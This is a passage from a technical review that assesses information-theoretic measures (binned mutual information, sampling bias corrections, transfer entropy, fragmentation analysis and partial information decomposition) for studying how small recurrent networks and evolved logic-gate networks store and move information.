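Binning can even make information appear to grow when no input arrives. Exact mutual information cannot grow this way, because a later hidden state that depends only on an earlier one cannot contain more information about the past. For example, suppose the unit with a self-weight of 2 starts at 0.1 or −0.1, depending on a fair bit, and its values are sorted into three bins of equal width. Both starting values fall in the middle bin, so the unit scores 0 bits. Two steps later the values are about 0.38 and −0.38, which fall in different bins, so the score is 1 bit. Anyone who tracks information across time steps needs to rule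 out this effect before concluding that information has moved into a unit.

### Sampling bias

Once an analyst has chosen the bins, the entropies still have to come from a limited number of samples. Counting makes entropy look too small on average. Two tosses of a fair coin show the same face half the time, which gives an estimate of 0 bits, and different faces half the time, which gives 1 bit. The average estimate is 0.5 bits, although the true entropy is 1. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, give the approximate shortfall for larger samples:

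(M − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

M is the number of states that can occur and N is the number of samples. The approximation requires enough samples for each state to occur many times.

Estimates of mutual information are usually too large. Mutual information is the entropy of the units minus their entropy given the fact. The analyst must estimate the second term separately for each value of the fact, from fewer samples, so its shortfall is larger and too little is subtracted. For a binary fact, if every state can occur with both values, the second shortfall is twice the first, and the estimate is too large by (M − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits, the same as the formula above. If each state occurs with only one value of the fact, the estimate is slightly too small, by 1/(2N ln 2) bits. The bias therefore inflates estimates most for sets of units that carry no information about a fact, and not at all for sets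 that determine it.

Twelve two-level units have up to 2¹² = 4,096 states. In the worst case, when all of them occur, the bias is about 0.30 bits with 10,000 samples and 0.05 bits with 60,000. Twenty units have up to 1,048,576 states, and with 60,000 samples the formula gives 12.6 bits. That figure shows that there are too few samples, but it is not a usable estimate of the bias, because each state would occur only 0.06 times on average. If all the states were equally likely, counting would underestimate the entropy by 4.2 bits, giving about 15.8 instead of 20. Nearly every sample would have a state to itself, so the estimated mutual information between the 20 units and an unrelated fair bit would be about 0.97 bits instead of zero.

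Hintze and Adami, who had 20 hidden units and 60,000 images of digits, acknowledge that their worst case fails the test, but argue that training confines the network to far fewer states. The measured entropy of their hidden layer was 3.319 bits, which corresponds to about 10 equally likely states, one for each digit. With M = 10, the bias would be 0.0001 bits.

This reply is mostly persuasive, but M counts every state that can occur, including rare ones. Suppose 10 common states account for 99% of samples and 100 rare states account for the rest. The entropy still corresponds to about 11 states, but M is 110, so the bias is about eleven times what the shortcut gives. With 60,000 samples, the bias would be 0.0013 bits, which is still negligible. With a few hundred samples it might not be, and reporting the number of occupied states would let readers judge whether the bias matters.

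The bias also grows with the number of units in a set, which distorts comparisons between single units and groups. In *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) simulated two neurons, each with four response levels, that responded at random to two stimuli. With 100 samples, the formula predicts about 0.02 bits of false information for each neuron and 0.11 bits for the pair. The pair's false information exceeds the sum for the two neurons by about 0.065 bits, and this excess looks like synergy. Across their simulations, the bias was much larger for synergy than for redundancy. A claim that a network stores a fact as the XOR pair does therefore needs more data than a claim that it keeps copies.

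Ince and colleagues describe several corrections. The simplest subtracts the formula's value from the estimate. Another calculates the information from all, half and a quarter of the samples, then extrapolates to an unlimited number. In the simulation in *A toolbox for the fast information analysis*, accurate estimates needed about 100 samples per possible response for each stimulus without correction, and about 3 with it. Twelve two-level units can have up to 4,096 states, so 3 samples per state would mean up to about 12,300 samples for each value of the fact.

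A common alternative is to pair the samples with facts at random and subtract the information that remains. The toolbox paper found that this subtracts far too much. Random pairing lets every state occur with every value of the fact, which creates bias that an informative unit did not have.

Sampling bias is easier to reduce in artificial networks than in brains, because an experimenter can easily generate more input sequences. If there are few possible inputs, the experimenter can run them all, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did with their 4,096 patterns. This removes sampling bias, but the information estimate still depends on the bins.

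### Defences and later estimators

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had anticipated part of the objection. In a discussion of "the crucial role of noise", they point out that information measures cannot distinguish a simple deterministic rule from a complicated one, and they propose adding a little noise to fix this. One can argue that binning plays the same role, since no later unit can exploit arbitrarily fine differences. That argument is a reasonable case for limiting precision, but it doesn't identify the right limit.

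Another defence is that the binned score describes geometry, even if it does not measure mutual information. Goldfeld and colleagues recommend it for tracking clusters because it takes little computation. Geiger's survey, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), reaches a similar view. Of the 20 entries in its table, 6 report compression, 5 report none and 9 have mixed results. Geiger argues that results from different estimators are not directly comparable, and that the width of the assumed noise plays much the same role as the width of a bin. Under this defence, a map of hidden units can show that a unit separates large blocks from small ones at a stated resolution, but not how much information about size the unit carries.

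Several later methods try to make the resolution less arbitrary. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) sets the bins according to the distribution of observed values, so that units with small and large ranges become comparable. This would fix the problem in the example with weights of 0.1 and 10, but it can also magnify trivial variation. Hintze and Adami abandoned splitting at the median because it forces every unit to use both levels equally, which they found inappropriate for most units.

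Goldfeld and colleagues can bound the error of their estimator for noisy networks, but the number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of units. For one set of curves, the bound required 4 billion samples, although 4 million were enough in practice.

Lorenzen and colleagues instead made rounding part of the network. The network rounds each unit's output to one of a fixed number of levels and passes on only the rounded value, so counting states gives the information that later layers receive. They found compression in the output layer in all their experiments. Among hidden layers, they found it only in the last one, and only with tanh. The original observation was therefore not just a product of binning, but it does not hold for networks in general. In networks with many units per layer, even coarse rounding left almost every input with its own state, so the measured information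 stayed at its maximum. This limits the method's use for sets of hidden units.

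## Transfer entropy tested on networks open to inspection, 2019 to 2022

Neuroscientists who apply transfer entropy to brain recordings can seldom check the result, because they rarely know how the recorded cells are wired. Every connection in an artificial network can be looked up, so Christoph Adami's group tested transfer entropy on networks of logic gates and on ordinary recurrent networks with continuous-valued units.

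### How much each logic gate hides

James, Barnett and Crutchfield had shown that transfer entropy fails when a unit computes the XOR of two others, but they had not shown how often useful networks contain such units. If such units are rare, the failure hardly matters in practice. In *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2020) set out to count them.

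Tehrani-Saleh and Adami started with single gates. A gate with two binary inputs, X and Y, and one binary output, Z, can compute 16 functions. For each function, they assumed that the inputs were independent fair bits, calculated the transfer entropy from each input to Z, and compared the sum with the entropy of Z. Because the inputs fully determine the output, any amount by which the sum falls short of Z's entropy is information that the pairwise transfer entropies don't capture.

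| Type of gate | Number of gates | Entropy of Z | Transfer from X | Transfer from Y | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant output | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy or inverse of one input | 4 | 1 | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| AND, OR and their variants | 8 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| XOR and its inverse, XNOR | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Transfer entropy has some error for ten of the 16 gates, but for eight of those the error is less than a quarter of the output's entropy. When a gate's output is also one of its inputs, the errors stay the same size but distort how much influence each input appears to have. An AND gate of this kind appears to receive 0.5 bits from the other unit and 0.31 bits from its own past, although the two influence it equally.

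### Motion detection and sound localisation

The networks were Markov Brains with 16 binary units and gates of the 16 types above. An evolutionary algorithm optimised them for one of two tasks. In motion detection, two neighbouring sensors each detect whether an object is present at two successive steps. The network must classify three of the 16 possible patterns as motion in one direction, three as motion in the other and ten as neither. In sound localisation, the same sound reaches two "ears" at slightly different times, and the network must use the delay to choose among five directions. For each task, 100 populations evolved for 10,000 generations. Of these, 98 produced a perfect motion detector and 71 a perfect sound localiser.

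Tehrani-Saleh and Adami then removed the gates one at a time and called a gate essential if removing it reduced performance. The motion detectors had 5.23 essential gates on average and the sound localisers 7.13. By the values in the table, transfer entropy would correctly assign 3.31 bits and misestimate 1.33 (about 29% of the total) in an average motion detector, and correctly assign 3.95 bits and misestimate 2.39 (about 38%) in an average sound localiser.

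If no essential gate had a constant output, these averages imply that a motion detector had, very roughly, 0.7 XOR-type gates, 3.1 AND- or OR-type gates and 1.4 gates that copied or inverted an input. The corresponding figures for a sound localiser are about 1.6, 4.2 and 1.3. Transfer entropy misjudges 1.06 more bits in sound localisation than in motion detection, and the additional XOR-type gates account for about 0.86 of them. The calculation also assumes fair, independent inputs, which units in a working network seldom have, and Tehrani-Saleh and Adami describe it as a crude estimate.

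### Arrows drawn from recordings

For a more direct test, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami recorded every unit while the networks performed their task, calculated the transfer entropy for every pair of units and counted any score above zero as an influence. They compared these influences with a map derived from the wiring. The map left out connections that cannot affect their target, such as those into a gate with a constant output. To find these connections, they calculated each unit's next value for all 65,536 possible states of the network.

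| Average per network | Motion detection | Sound localisation |
|---|---|---|
| True influences among 256 ordered pairs | about 9 | about 13 |
| True influences found | 6.8 (73.1%) | 10.1 (78.7%) |
| False alarms | 19.0 | 45.1 |
| False alarms as a share of unconnected pairs | 7.7% | 18.5% |
| False alarms as a share of all positive scores | 74% | 82% |

The last two rows differ so much because most pairs of units have no direct influence on each other, so even a low error rate among them produces many false positives. A positive score is still informative, since it was about nine times as common among connected pairs as among unconnected ones in motion detection and about four times as common in sound localisation. But in a diagram with an arrow for every positive score, roughly three out of four arrows would be wrong for a motion detector and four out of five for a sound localiser. Some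 of the wrong arrows would point backwards, from a unit to one of its sources.

Sound localisers had more XOR-type gates, yet transfer entropy found slightly more of their connections, so the mix of gates does not explain the share of true influences found. One likely reason is that a unit in a working network does not receive every combination of inputs equally often. Suppose an XOR gate's inputs X and Y are never both 1, and the other three combinations are equally common. The gate then behaves exactly like an OR gate, and the transfer entropy from X to the output Z is 0.25 bits instead of zero, if Z's own past is uninformative. Because any positive score counted as a hit, even a small imbalance could reveal an XOR connection. Uneven inputs can also hide a connection. An AND gate input that is always 1 during the task has zero transfer entropy, although the wiring map correctly lists it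 as an influence.

The false alarms are harder to dismiss as a shortage of data. The networks are deterministic and Tehrani-Saleh and Adami ran every trial in the task, so further recordings would only repeat the first ones. The complete set is very small, with 16 trials for motion detection and 5 for sound localisation. Each trial has four recorded steps, which gives totals of 48 and 15 transitions from one state to the next.

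With so few transitions, the trial schedule alone can create an apparent flow. Suppose that in every trial unit A is on only at the second step and unit B only at the third. When B is off, it comes on next only if A is on, so T(A→B) is 0.67 bits, even if no path connects the two units. Neither unit carries any information about the stimulus. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami similarly attribute backward arrows to periodic signals that create accidental correlations. They note that including more past steps would reduce these false alarms but also hide more true influences, unless the task supplied more data.

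### Sets of units in a trained recurrent network

Logic-gate networks are sparse, so the natural test is whether transfer entropy detects that a connection exists. In a standard recurrent network, every hidden unit feeds into every other, so it is more useful to ask which connections matter. Hintze and Adami first studied this in *Cryptic information transfer in differently-trained recurrent neural networks* (2020). They found no correlation between the transfer entropy of single pairs of units and the importance of the weight between them, whether the network was trained by backpropagation or by evolution.

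One possible explanation was that groups of units carry the information jointly, so pairwise scores miss it. *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation* (Hintze and Adami, 2022) tested this by repeating the analysis with sets of source units. The networks were simple recurrent (Elman) networks with 4 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs. The input was a row of four cells showing a block that was large or small, bright or dark, and on the left or the right. The network had to identify which of the eight possible blocks had appeared. The block was shown for two successive steps out of four, at the start, middle or end, and the input was blank at the other steps. With three timings for each of the eight blocks, there were 24 sequences.

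Hintze and Adami trained 50 networks by backpropagation and evolved another 50 with a genetic algorithm. All 100 classified every sequence correctly, so differences in accuracy could not explain any difference in how information moved.

To calculate transfer entropy, they split each hidden unit's values into two levels at the median and used one past step. The target was always a single unit, and the source was a set of 1 to 15 of the other units. They drew 100 samples from each network at each set size.

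Importance was measured as the average share of performance the network lost when random noise was added to all the weights from the source set to the target at every step of the computation. The upper limit of the noise rose from 0 to 4 in 21 stages.

Hintze and Adami found no correlation between a set's transfer entropy and its importance, at any set size, in either group of networks. The two should have been correlated if transfer entropy measured information that passes through these weights and that the task requires.

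### What the missing correlation means

The paper reports that the p-values reject the hypothesis that transfer and importance are correlated. But a significance test assumes no correlation, so a high p-value means only that the data do not contradict that assumption.

The result still makes a strong overall trend unlikely, because the samples were large. Each training method had 5,000 points at each set size. If these had been independent, even a rank correlation of 0.03 would have been significant at the 5% level. But they were not independent, because many came from the same network. With 15 source units there are only 16 possible choices of target, so the 100 samples from a network must have included many repeats.

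Pooling the networks could also have hidden a real relationship. Transfer and importance might rise together within each network, but if networks with more transfer also tolerate noise better, the two trends can cancel in the combined data. This is possible because, as the sets grew, the evolved networks on average had more transfer than the backpropagation networks and lost less performance. A separate correlation for each network would be more informative. Rank correlation also detects only a consistent rise or fall, so it would miss a relationship in which importance peaks at intermediate levels of transfer.

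The measure of importance is also flawed, because it can make an unused connection look important. The noise was never negative, so at the highest setting it added 2 to each weight on average. If the original weight was 0, the test created a new connection rather than disturbing an existing one. Suppose the source unit is always close to 1 and has no connection to the target. It has no entropy, so its transfer entropy is zero, yet adding 2 to the weight could push the target to its upper limit and ruin the output. Setting the weight to 0 would correctly show that the network doesn't use the connection.

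The median split can create the opposite mismatch, in which transfer entropy is high but the connection contributes very little. It gives two equally common levels even to a unit that varies only between 0.50 and 0.51. Such small changes have almost no effect on the target through an ordinary weight, but they can predict the target's next value if both units respond to the same input.

### Why large source sets reach a ceiling

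These problems apply to source sets of any size, but the small number of sequences causes another problem for large sets. Twenty-four sequences of four steps contain 72 transitions between recorded hidden states. If every sequence starts from the same initial state, the hidden states are identical as long as the input is blank, so the 72 transitions start from at most 50 different states, 48 of which occur only once.

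Fifteen two-level units can distinguish up to 32,768 states, but only 50 occur. If a source set distinguishes all 50, each of the 48 states that occur only once identifies a single transition, and with it the target's next value. These states make up two thirds of the data. The prediction would be just as good if all the weights from the source set to the target were 0. Replacing the target's 72 next values with coin tosses would still give an estimated transfer entropy of about 0.67 bits, out of a possible 1.

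The lack of correlation at large set sizes is therefore weak evidence about the networks. Once the source sets identify nearly every state, the remaining differences in transfer entropy mostly reflect how predictable each target is from its own past, so there is little reason to expect them to follow the importance of the weights. A useful control would be to run two networks on the same 24 sequences and measure transfer entropy from a source set in one to a target in the other. No weights connect the two networks, so any transfer entropy must come from their shared input and the small number of transitions.

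The ceiling does not explain the result for single pairs. With two levels each, the source, the target and the target's next value have only eight combinations, so 72 transitions are enough for a reasonable estimate. The lack of correlation for pairs is better evidence that transfer entropy is a poor guide to which weights are important, although the median split and the one-sided noise may have contributed to it.

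### The peaks at two and three units

Hintze and Adami also divided each set's transfer entropy by the number of source units. The result was highest for sets of three in the evolved networks and sets of two in the backpropagation networks. They conclude that evolution concentrates information transfer more effectively, and that the larger sets make the evolved networks robust because they hold information redundantly.

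The peaks do not fit well with redundancy. If units repeated each other's information, a second unit would add less than the first, and transfer per unit would fall from the start. A peak at two means that an average pair transfers more than twice as much as an average single unit, which, taken at face value, is synergy. Yet Hintze and Adami suggest that encryption plays no role in recurrent networks of this type, because XOR is difficult for them to compute. It is not impossible, though, since Elman's network with two hidden units learned to predict the XOR of two successive bits.

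Coincidences in a small data set are another possible explanation. For 72 transitions, the standard formula for sampling bias gives up to 0.02 bits of false transfer from one source unit, 0.06 from two and 0.14 from three. The bias per unit therefore rises with set size, from 0.02 to 0.03 to 0.05 bits. But the target can receive at most 1 bit in total, so the maximum transfer per unit falls as the set grows, reaching 0.07 bits for a set of 15. Together, these two effects would produce an early rise followed by a fall, even without synergy.

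The number of transitions does not explain the difference between the training methods, since it was the same for both groups of networks. The evolved networks' units were more predictable from larger sets of units. This could reflect a difference in information transfer, but the hidden units may also have been less correlated with one another, so that each additional unit distinguished more states.

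No obvious difference in the weights explained this result. The two weight distributions had a similar shape and range, and their cumulative distributions differed by at most 1.9 percentage points, a small but statistically significant gap (p = 0.0198). The evolved networks did have more weights at or near zero.

The evolved networks may be more robust because evolution favours tolerance to noise directly. A genetic algorithm makes random changes to weights in every generation, which gives an advantage to networks whose offspring still work after such changes. Backpropagation applies no comparable pressure, so the difference in robustness does not require an explanation in terms of information.

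### False connections in strongly recurrent networks

Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, showed that the problem of units predicting each other without a direct connection can persist even with unlimited data from every unit. They simulated rings of model neurons in which every unit has the same pattern of weights to the units around it, and varied only the strength of those weights. Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020) describes three regimes. With weak weights, the network mainly responds to its input, as a sensory circuit does. Medium weights amplify the input, and strong weights let the network keep a pattern of activity as a memory.

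In the strong regime, activity forms several separate bumps around the ring. Units in different bumps are active together even when they have no direct connection. A good method should "explain away" such correlations by attributing them to the connections that exist. Although the methods that Das and Fiete tested worked in different ways, they made the same kind of error, inferring connections between unconnected units.

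Das and Fiete trace the error to a mismatch between how the network works and the model the analyst fits. Suppose unit C drives both A and B, and each takes the value tanh(2C) one step later. C is constant within each run but varies between runs. An analyst tries to predict A's next value as a weighted sum of B and C. After the first step, B already equals tanh(2C), so the best fit gives B a weight of 1 and C a weight of 0. This fit includes a connection from B to A that does not exist and omits the real one from C, and adding more runs does not correct it. If the analyst had included the tanh function in the model, the fit would have recovered the correct weights, 2 for C and 0 for B.

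Transfer entropy does not assume a weighted sum, so it avoids this mismatch. But the usual pairwise version leaves out all other units, so it cannot correct for correlations they cause. Even a version that conditions on them uses only their binned values. If two levels are too few to capture what C sends to A, B can still improve the prediction of A and receive a false score.

Later work found similar errors. Yoon (2025), in *Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses*, simulated a ring of 100 units over 4.8 million time steps. A generalised linear model, a standard statistical method, inferred false connections and had a normalised error of 0.244. Yoon's own method, a neural network that learns the connections while predicting the units' activity, reduced the error to 0.061. However, it assumes that the connection between any two units is equally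 strong in both directions, which is true of the simulated ring but not, in general, of a trained recurrent network. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* also links stronger coupling to larger errors, in this case those that arise when unrecorded activity is correlated over time.

The finding matters for anyone who reads transfer scores as a map of an artificial network's connections, even though an engineer can inspect the weights directly. A recurrent network that must hold a fact through a delay needs recurrent weights strong enough to maintain it, and Das and Fiete found the largest distortions in this regime. High scores between units that share the stored fact may therefore reflect the memory itself rather than the connections that maintain it.

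Das and Fiete suggest pushing the network far from its usual activity with a simple suppressive input. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) recommends collecting data shortly after this disturbance, before the network returns to its correlated patterns. In an artificial network, an experimenter could go further by setting the hidden units to thousands of random combinations and recording one step from each. This would break the correlations between source units and remove the shortage of transitions in Hintze and Adami's experiment. Like a knockout, however, it could create hidden states that never occur during the task.

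## Information held jointly by several units, 2021 to 2022

Transfer entropy between pairs of units does not detect information that a unit receives only from several others together. Bohm and colleagues address this by testing sets of units, starting with the smallest. Their method, fragmentation analysis, requires the joint state of all units at every step. Neuroscientists seldom have such a recording, but anyone can make one for an artificial network.

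### Informative sets and fragmentation

Let Y be a feature to locate, such as the direction of a block, and let θ be a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst chooses. A set of units S passes the test if

I(S;Y) ≥ θ H(Y)

so that it accounts for at least the fraction θ of the uncertainty about Y. It is a distinct informative set if no smaller set inside it also passes. The fragmentation of Y is the size of its smallest distinct informative set, or −1 if no set passes.

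In the copy pair, each unit is a distinct informative set, and the fragmentation is 1. In the XOR pair, the fragmentation is 2 for any θ above 0. In other cases, it depends on θ. If the fact is A AND B, each unit accounts for 38% of the fact's entropy, so the fragmentation is 1 at θ = 0.3 and 2 at θ = 0.5. A fragmentation of 2 can also occur without encryption. A fact with four values, stored as one binary digit in each unit, has a fragmentation of 2 at θ = 1, although each unit alone provides half of the information.

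The fragmentation matrix distinguishes these cases. Its rows are features, its columns are the non-empty sets of units, and each entry is I(S;Y) divided by H(Y). The entries for A, B and both together are 0, 0 and 1 for the XOR pair, and 0.5, 0.5 and 1 for the two digits. Eight hidden units give 255 columns, and each further unit roughly doubles the number, so 40 units would give about a trillion. An analyst who wants only the fragmentation can stop at the first set that passes, but Bohm and colleagues accept that their method is limited to small networks for now.

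### Flow graphs

Bohm and colleagues build a second matrix to follow information through a network. Its features are the hidden and output units at time t, and its predictors are all sets of input and hidden units at time t − 1. They set θ to 1 and draw an arrow to each unit from every member of its distinct informative sets. The arrow is black if the member belongs to all of these sets and red if it belongs to only some, because the recording is then not enough to tell which set determines the unit. The label on each arrow gives the share of the target's entropy that the source accounts for alone. Each input of an XOR therefore gets a black arrow labelled 0, whereas pairwise transfer entropy would show no connection.

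Black arrows are also more reliable than positive transfer scores, about three quarters of which were false alarms in Tehrani-Saleh and Adami's motion detectors. In a deterministic network, a unit's true sources always predict it perfectly, so at least one distinct informative set contains only true sources. Any unit that belongs to every distinct informative set must therefore be a true source. This guarantee requires a recording of every unit at full precision, and it fails if binning merges states that lead to different outcomes.

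Red arrows can come from units that only mirror the real source. In a logic-gate network, the wiring rules out some of these units, because many units have no path to the target. In a standard recurrent network, every hidden unit feeds into every other, so the wiring would rule out almost none.

### A delay built from two XOR steps

In the first task, n-back, a network receives one random bit per step and must output the bits it received 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8 steps earlier. Bohm and colleagues evolved 250 populations of Markov Brains with eight hidden units for 40,000 generations, and 100 of the populations produced a perfect solver.

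They describe four of these solvers. The simplest passes each bit along a chain of units, so every output has a fragmentation of 1. In another, one output depends on a pair of hidden units, neither of which carries any information about it on its own. This circuit has three hidden units, here called P, K and M. At each step, K copies the previous value of P, M takes the XOR of the previous values of P and K, and the output takes the XOR of the previous values of K and M.

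| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (signal) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| K | – | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| M | – | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | – | – | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The output repeats the signal P three steps late. If P is x₁ at step 1 and x₂ at step 2, then at step 3 unit K holds x₂ and unit M holds x₁ XOR x₂. XORing the two units gives x₁, the output at step 4, because the two x₂ terms cancel. For random bits, K and M each share 0 bits of information with that output but together share 1 bit, so they form an XOR pair.

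The circuit also shows how a knockout can mislead. If an experimenter holds K at 0 throughout, M copies P and the output copies M, so the signal arrives intact but one step early. Because the bits are random, the output is right only half the time, as it would be if the information had been destroyed.

Bohm and colleagues report that it is not rare for networks to encrypt a signal and later decrypt it, even though a chain of plain copies would do the same job. In one network, every output has a fragmentation of 1, but a hidden unit in the middle still helps encrypt and decrypt a signal, so looking only at the outputs can miss encryption earlier in the network. In the most complex of the four networks, one output and three hidden units each have a fragmentation of 3.

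A network that solves the n-back task perfectly must remember each bit until it is due for output eight steps later, so its eight binary units must hold eight independent bits. It can give each bit its own unit or mix several bits together, but it has no capacity for redundant copies. The n-back results therefore show that evolution often mixes bits when it could have kept them separate, but not that networks with spare units would use synergy more than redundancy.

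### Block catching and the cost of complex flow

The second task is a harder version of the block-catching task from 2018. The agent must catch blocks two cells wide and avoid blocks four cells wide, whichever way they drift. It must catch blocks three cells wide if they drift right and avoid them if they drift left. Three widths, two directions and 20 starting positions make 120 trials. In this task, the rows of the fragmentation matrix are facts about the world, such as the block's width and direction.

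Even in the last quarter of each trial, the hidden units of perfect solvers held incomplete information about many of these facts. Bohm and colleagues suggest that the agent may use its position relative to the block as an external memory, read through its sensors, or that it may decide early and then forget the facts behind the decision. In the simplest network they show, one hidden unit held the direction to move, and any information about width was gone. An accurate map of the hidden state can therefore leave out facts that guided the behaviour.

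The flow graphs were simpler late in the trial than over the whole trial. In the most complex network, information took up to five steps to travel from sensors to motors over the full trial. Late in the trial, it passed through one hidden unit at most, and a feedback loop between two hidden units was gone. Bohm and colleagues compare this with learning a piano piece, where laborious processing gives way to a simpler routine.

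Some of the simplification may occur because the network visits fewer states late in the trial, even though its wiring stays the same. In the simplest network, three of the four sensors never switch on during that period. A sensor that never changes has no entropy, so it gets no arrow, even if the network would respond to it switching on.

Bohm and colleagues tested whether complex information flow makes solvers more vulnerable to mutation. They made 100 mutated copies of each perfect solver of this task and divided the copies' average score by the original's. Solvers with more arrows in their flow graphs lost more performance. In Markov Brains, this could be because more arrows mean more gates, and therefore more places for mutations to occur. But the same trend appeared in recurrent neural networks, which have a fixed number of weights.

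The result links fragility to complex information flow, and Bohm and colleagues suspect that fragmentation and encryption are responsible. The number of arrows is a crude measure for testing this explanation because it combines red arrows, which come from redundant sets, with black arrows, which come from sources that the target needs jointly. The two kinds should have opposite effects on robustness.

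### Partial information decomposition

Fragmentation analysis shows which sets of units reveal a chosen feature. Partial information decomposition, Williams and Beer's method, instead divides the information in a set into parts. For two units X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, it requires that

I(Y;X₁,X₂) = U₁ + U₂ + R + S

I(Y;X₁) = U₁ + R

I(Y;X₂) = U₂ + R

U₁ and U₂ are the unique information in each unit, R is the redundant information and S is the synergistic information. The three equations contain these four unknowns. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains that a value for any one of them determines the other three, but classical information theory doesn't provide one, so the analyst has to add a definition.

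Williams and Beer define redundancy. For each value of the target, they calculate the "specific information" that each unit provides about that value, keep the smaller amount and average the results. Pakman, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables*, use a definition of unique information from 2014, known as BROJA:

U₁ = min I(Y;X₁|X₂)

The minimum ranges over all joint distributions that preserve the relation between Y and each single unit, while the relation between the two units may change. The definition comes from decision theory. U₁ is 0 exactly when, for every decision about Y, someone who sees only X₂ can do at least as well as someone who sees only X₁.

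The two definitions agree on the toy pairs but not in every case. In the last two rows below, the fact consists of two independent fair bits, S₁ and S₂. The unique column sums the unique information from both units, and all values are in bits.

| What the two units hold | Three-way term | Unique, redundant, synergistic (Williams and Beer) | Unique, redundant, synergistic (BROJA) |
|---|---|---|---|
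| Copy pair | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| XOR pair | −1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| S₁ in one unit, S₂ in the other | 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| S₁ copied in both units, S₂ as an XOR pair | 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |

The last two rows are the best argument for decomposition. The units store information in completely different ways, yet the three-way term is 0 in both rows. In the last row, this is because redundancy and synergy cancel. BROJA distinguishes the two cases, but Williams and Beer's definition does not, and it assigns one bit of redundancy to two units that share no information.

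Bohm and colleagues object that specific information is not additive and was constructed to avoid negative values. This measure scores an observation by how far it shifts the probabilities of another variable. Suppose one observation raises the probability that a fair bit is 1 from 0.5 to 0.9, and another brings it back to 0.5. The observations score 0.53 and 0.74 bits, although together they leave the probability unchanged. Bohm and colleagues prefer to keep negative values, which they interpret as encryption.

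This objection applies to Williams and Beer's definition but not to BROJA, which uses only ordinary conditional mutual information. Fragmentation analysis can also distinguish the last two rows if the analyst treats S₁ and S₂ as separate features. Each bit then appears in one unit in the third row, while in the fourth row S₁ appears in both units and S₂ appears only when the two units are considered together. A decomposition is therefore most useful when the analyst does not know which features to look for.

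The larger difficulty is choosing a definition. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025), which decomposes the information reaching single units of a recurrent memory network, still refers to "a plethora of different redundancy measures". Pakman and colleagues cite a proof that no decomposition can have every property that seems desirable, and regard the competing definitions as answers to different practical questions. This view is reasonable, but it means a statement such as "this network is 40% synergistic" is meaningless unless the analyst names the definition used.

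*A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2022) combines decomposition with the idea behind fragmentation. Its measure is the average number of units an observer needs together to obtain each part of the information, weighted by the size of that part. The copy pair scores 1 and the XOR pair scores 2. For A AND B, 0.311 bits are available from one unit and 0.5 bits only from two, so the score is (0.311 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) / 0.811, or about 1.6. Unlike fragmentation, the measure needs no threshold θ, but like decomposition, it depends on how redundancy is defined.

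### Five-unit networks on XOR tasks

BROJA originally applied only to discrete variables. Pakman and colleagues extended it to continuous ones, which removes the need for bins. They also proved that rescaling a unit's values does not change any of the four parts. Like adaptive bins, this invariance helps when analyzing units with small values but can magnify trivial variation.

The decomposition also split transfer entropy into a unique part and a synergistic part. In one simulation, three chaotic units drove a network of 100 units, with no connections in the other direction. Each pair of a driving unit and a driven unit had only synergistic, not redundant, information about the driven unit's future. Transfer entropy alone recovered the connections correctly, and the decomposition described how the signals combined.

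The experiment most relevant to hidden units used recurrent networks with five tanh units, trained by backpropagation. The input was a point near one of K cluster centres spaced around a circle, with clusters alternating between two classes. With four clusters this is a noisy XOR problem, and the harder versions had six, eight and ten. The network received the point only at step 0 and had to output its class at step 10. Pakman and colleagues decomposed the information that each pair of hidden units held about the output one step later.

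On average, unique, redundant and synergistic information all rose with the number of clusters, but individual networks differed widely at every level of difficulty. Some had more unique information than synergy, and plots of each unit's response to the input showed a "grandmother cell", a unit that could classify much of the input space alone. Others had more synergy and no such unit. One network for the ten-cluster task had a unit with an average unique information of 1.74 and a synergy of only 0.13.

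A network can therefore solve an XOR task without storing its answer synergistically. The class depends jointly on the two input coordinates, but the recurrent steps can compute it and leave the result in one unit. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) analysed thousands of recurrent networks trained on memory and decision-making tasks. They also found that networks with equal performance can have very different internal solutions.

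The numbers for single units are less reliable than the plots. The last two equations of the decomposition imply that U₁ − U₂ = I(Y;X₁) − I(Y;X₂), so the unit that shares the most information with the output must have unique information relative to every other unit. In the published values for eight clusters, the unit with the highest mutual information, 3.39, has an average unique information of 0.01, but the equation requires at least 1.4. Pakman and colleagues acknowledge several possible sources of bias in their estimates, and this gap suggests that the bias can be large.

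The analysis also considers only pairs. "Unique" means that one other unit lacks the information, and the remaining three might still supply it.

### Synergy in ordinary trained networks

Besides the difficulty of XOR, Hintze and Adami cite recordings from macaque brains to support their view that encryption plays no role in recurrent networks. In these recordings, a group of neurons loses information only gradually as neurons drop out, whereas encrypted information would disappear abruptly when a key was lost. They acknowledge that other tasks might give different results.

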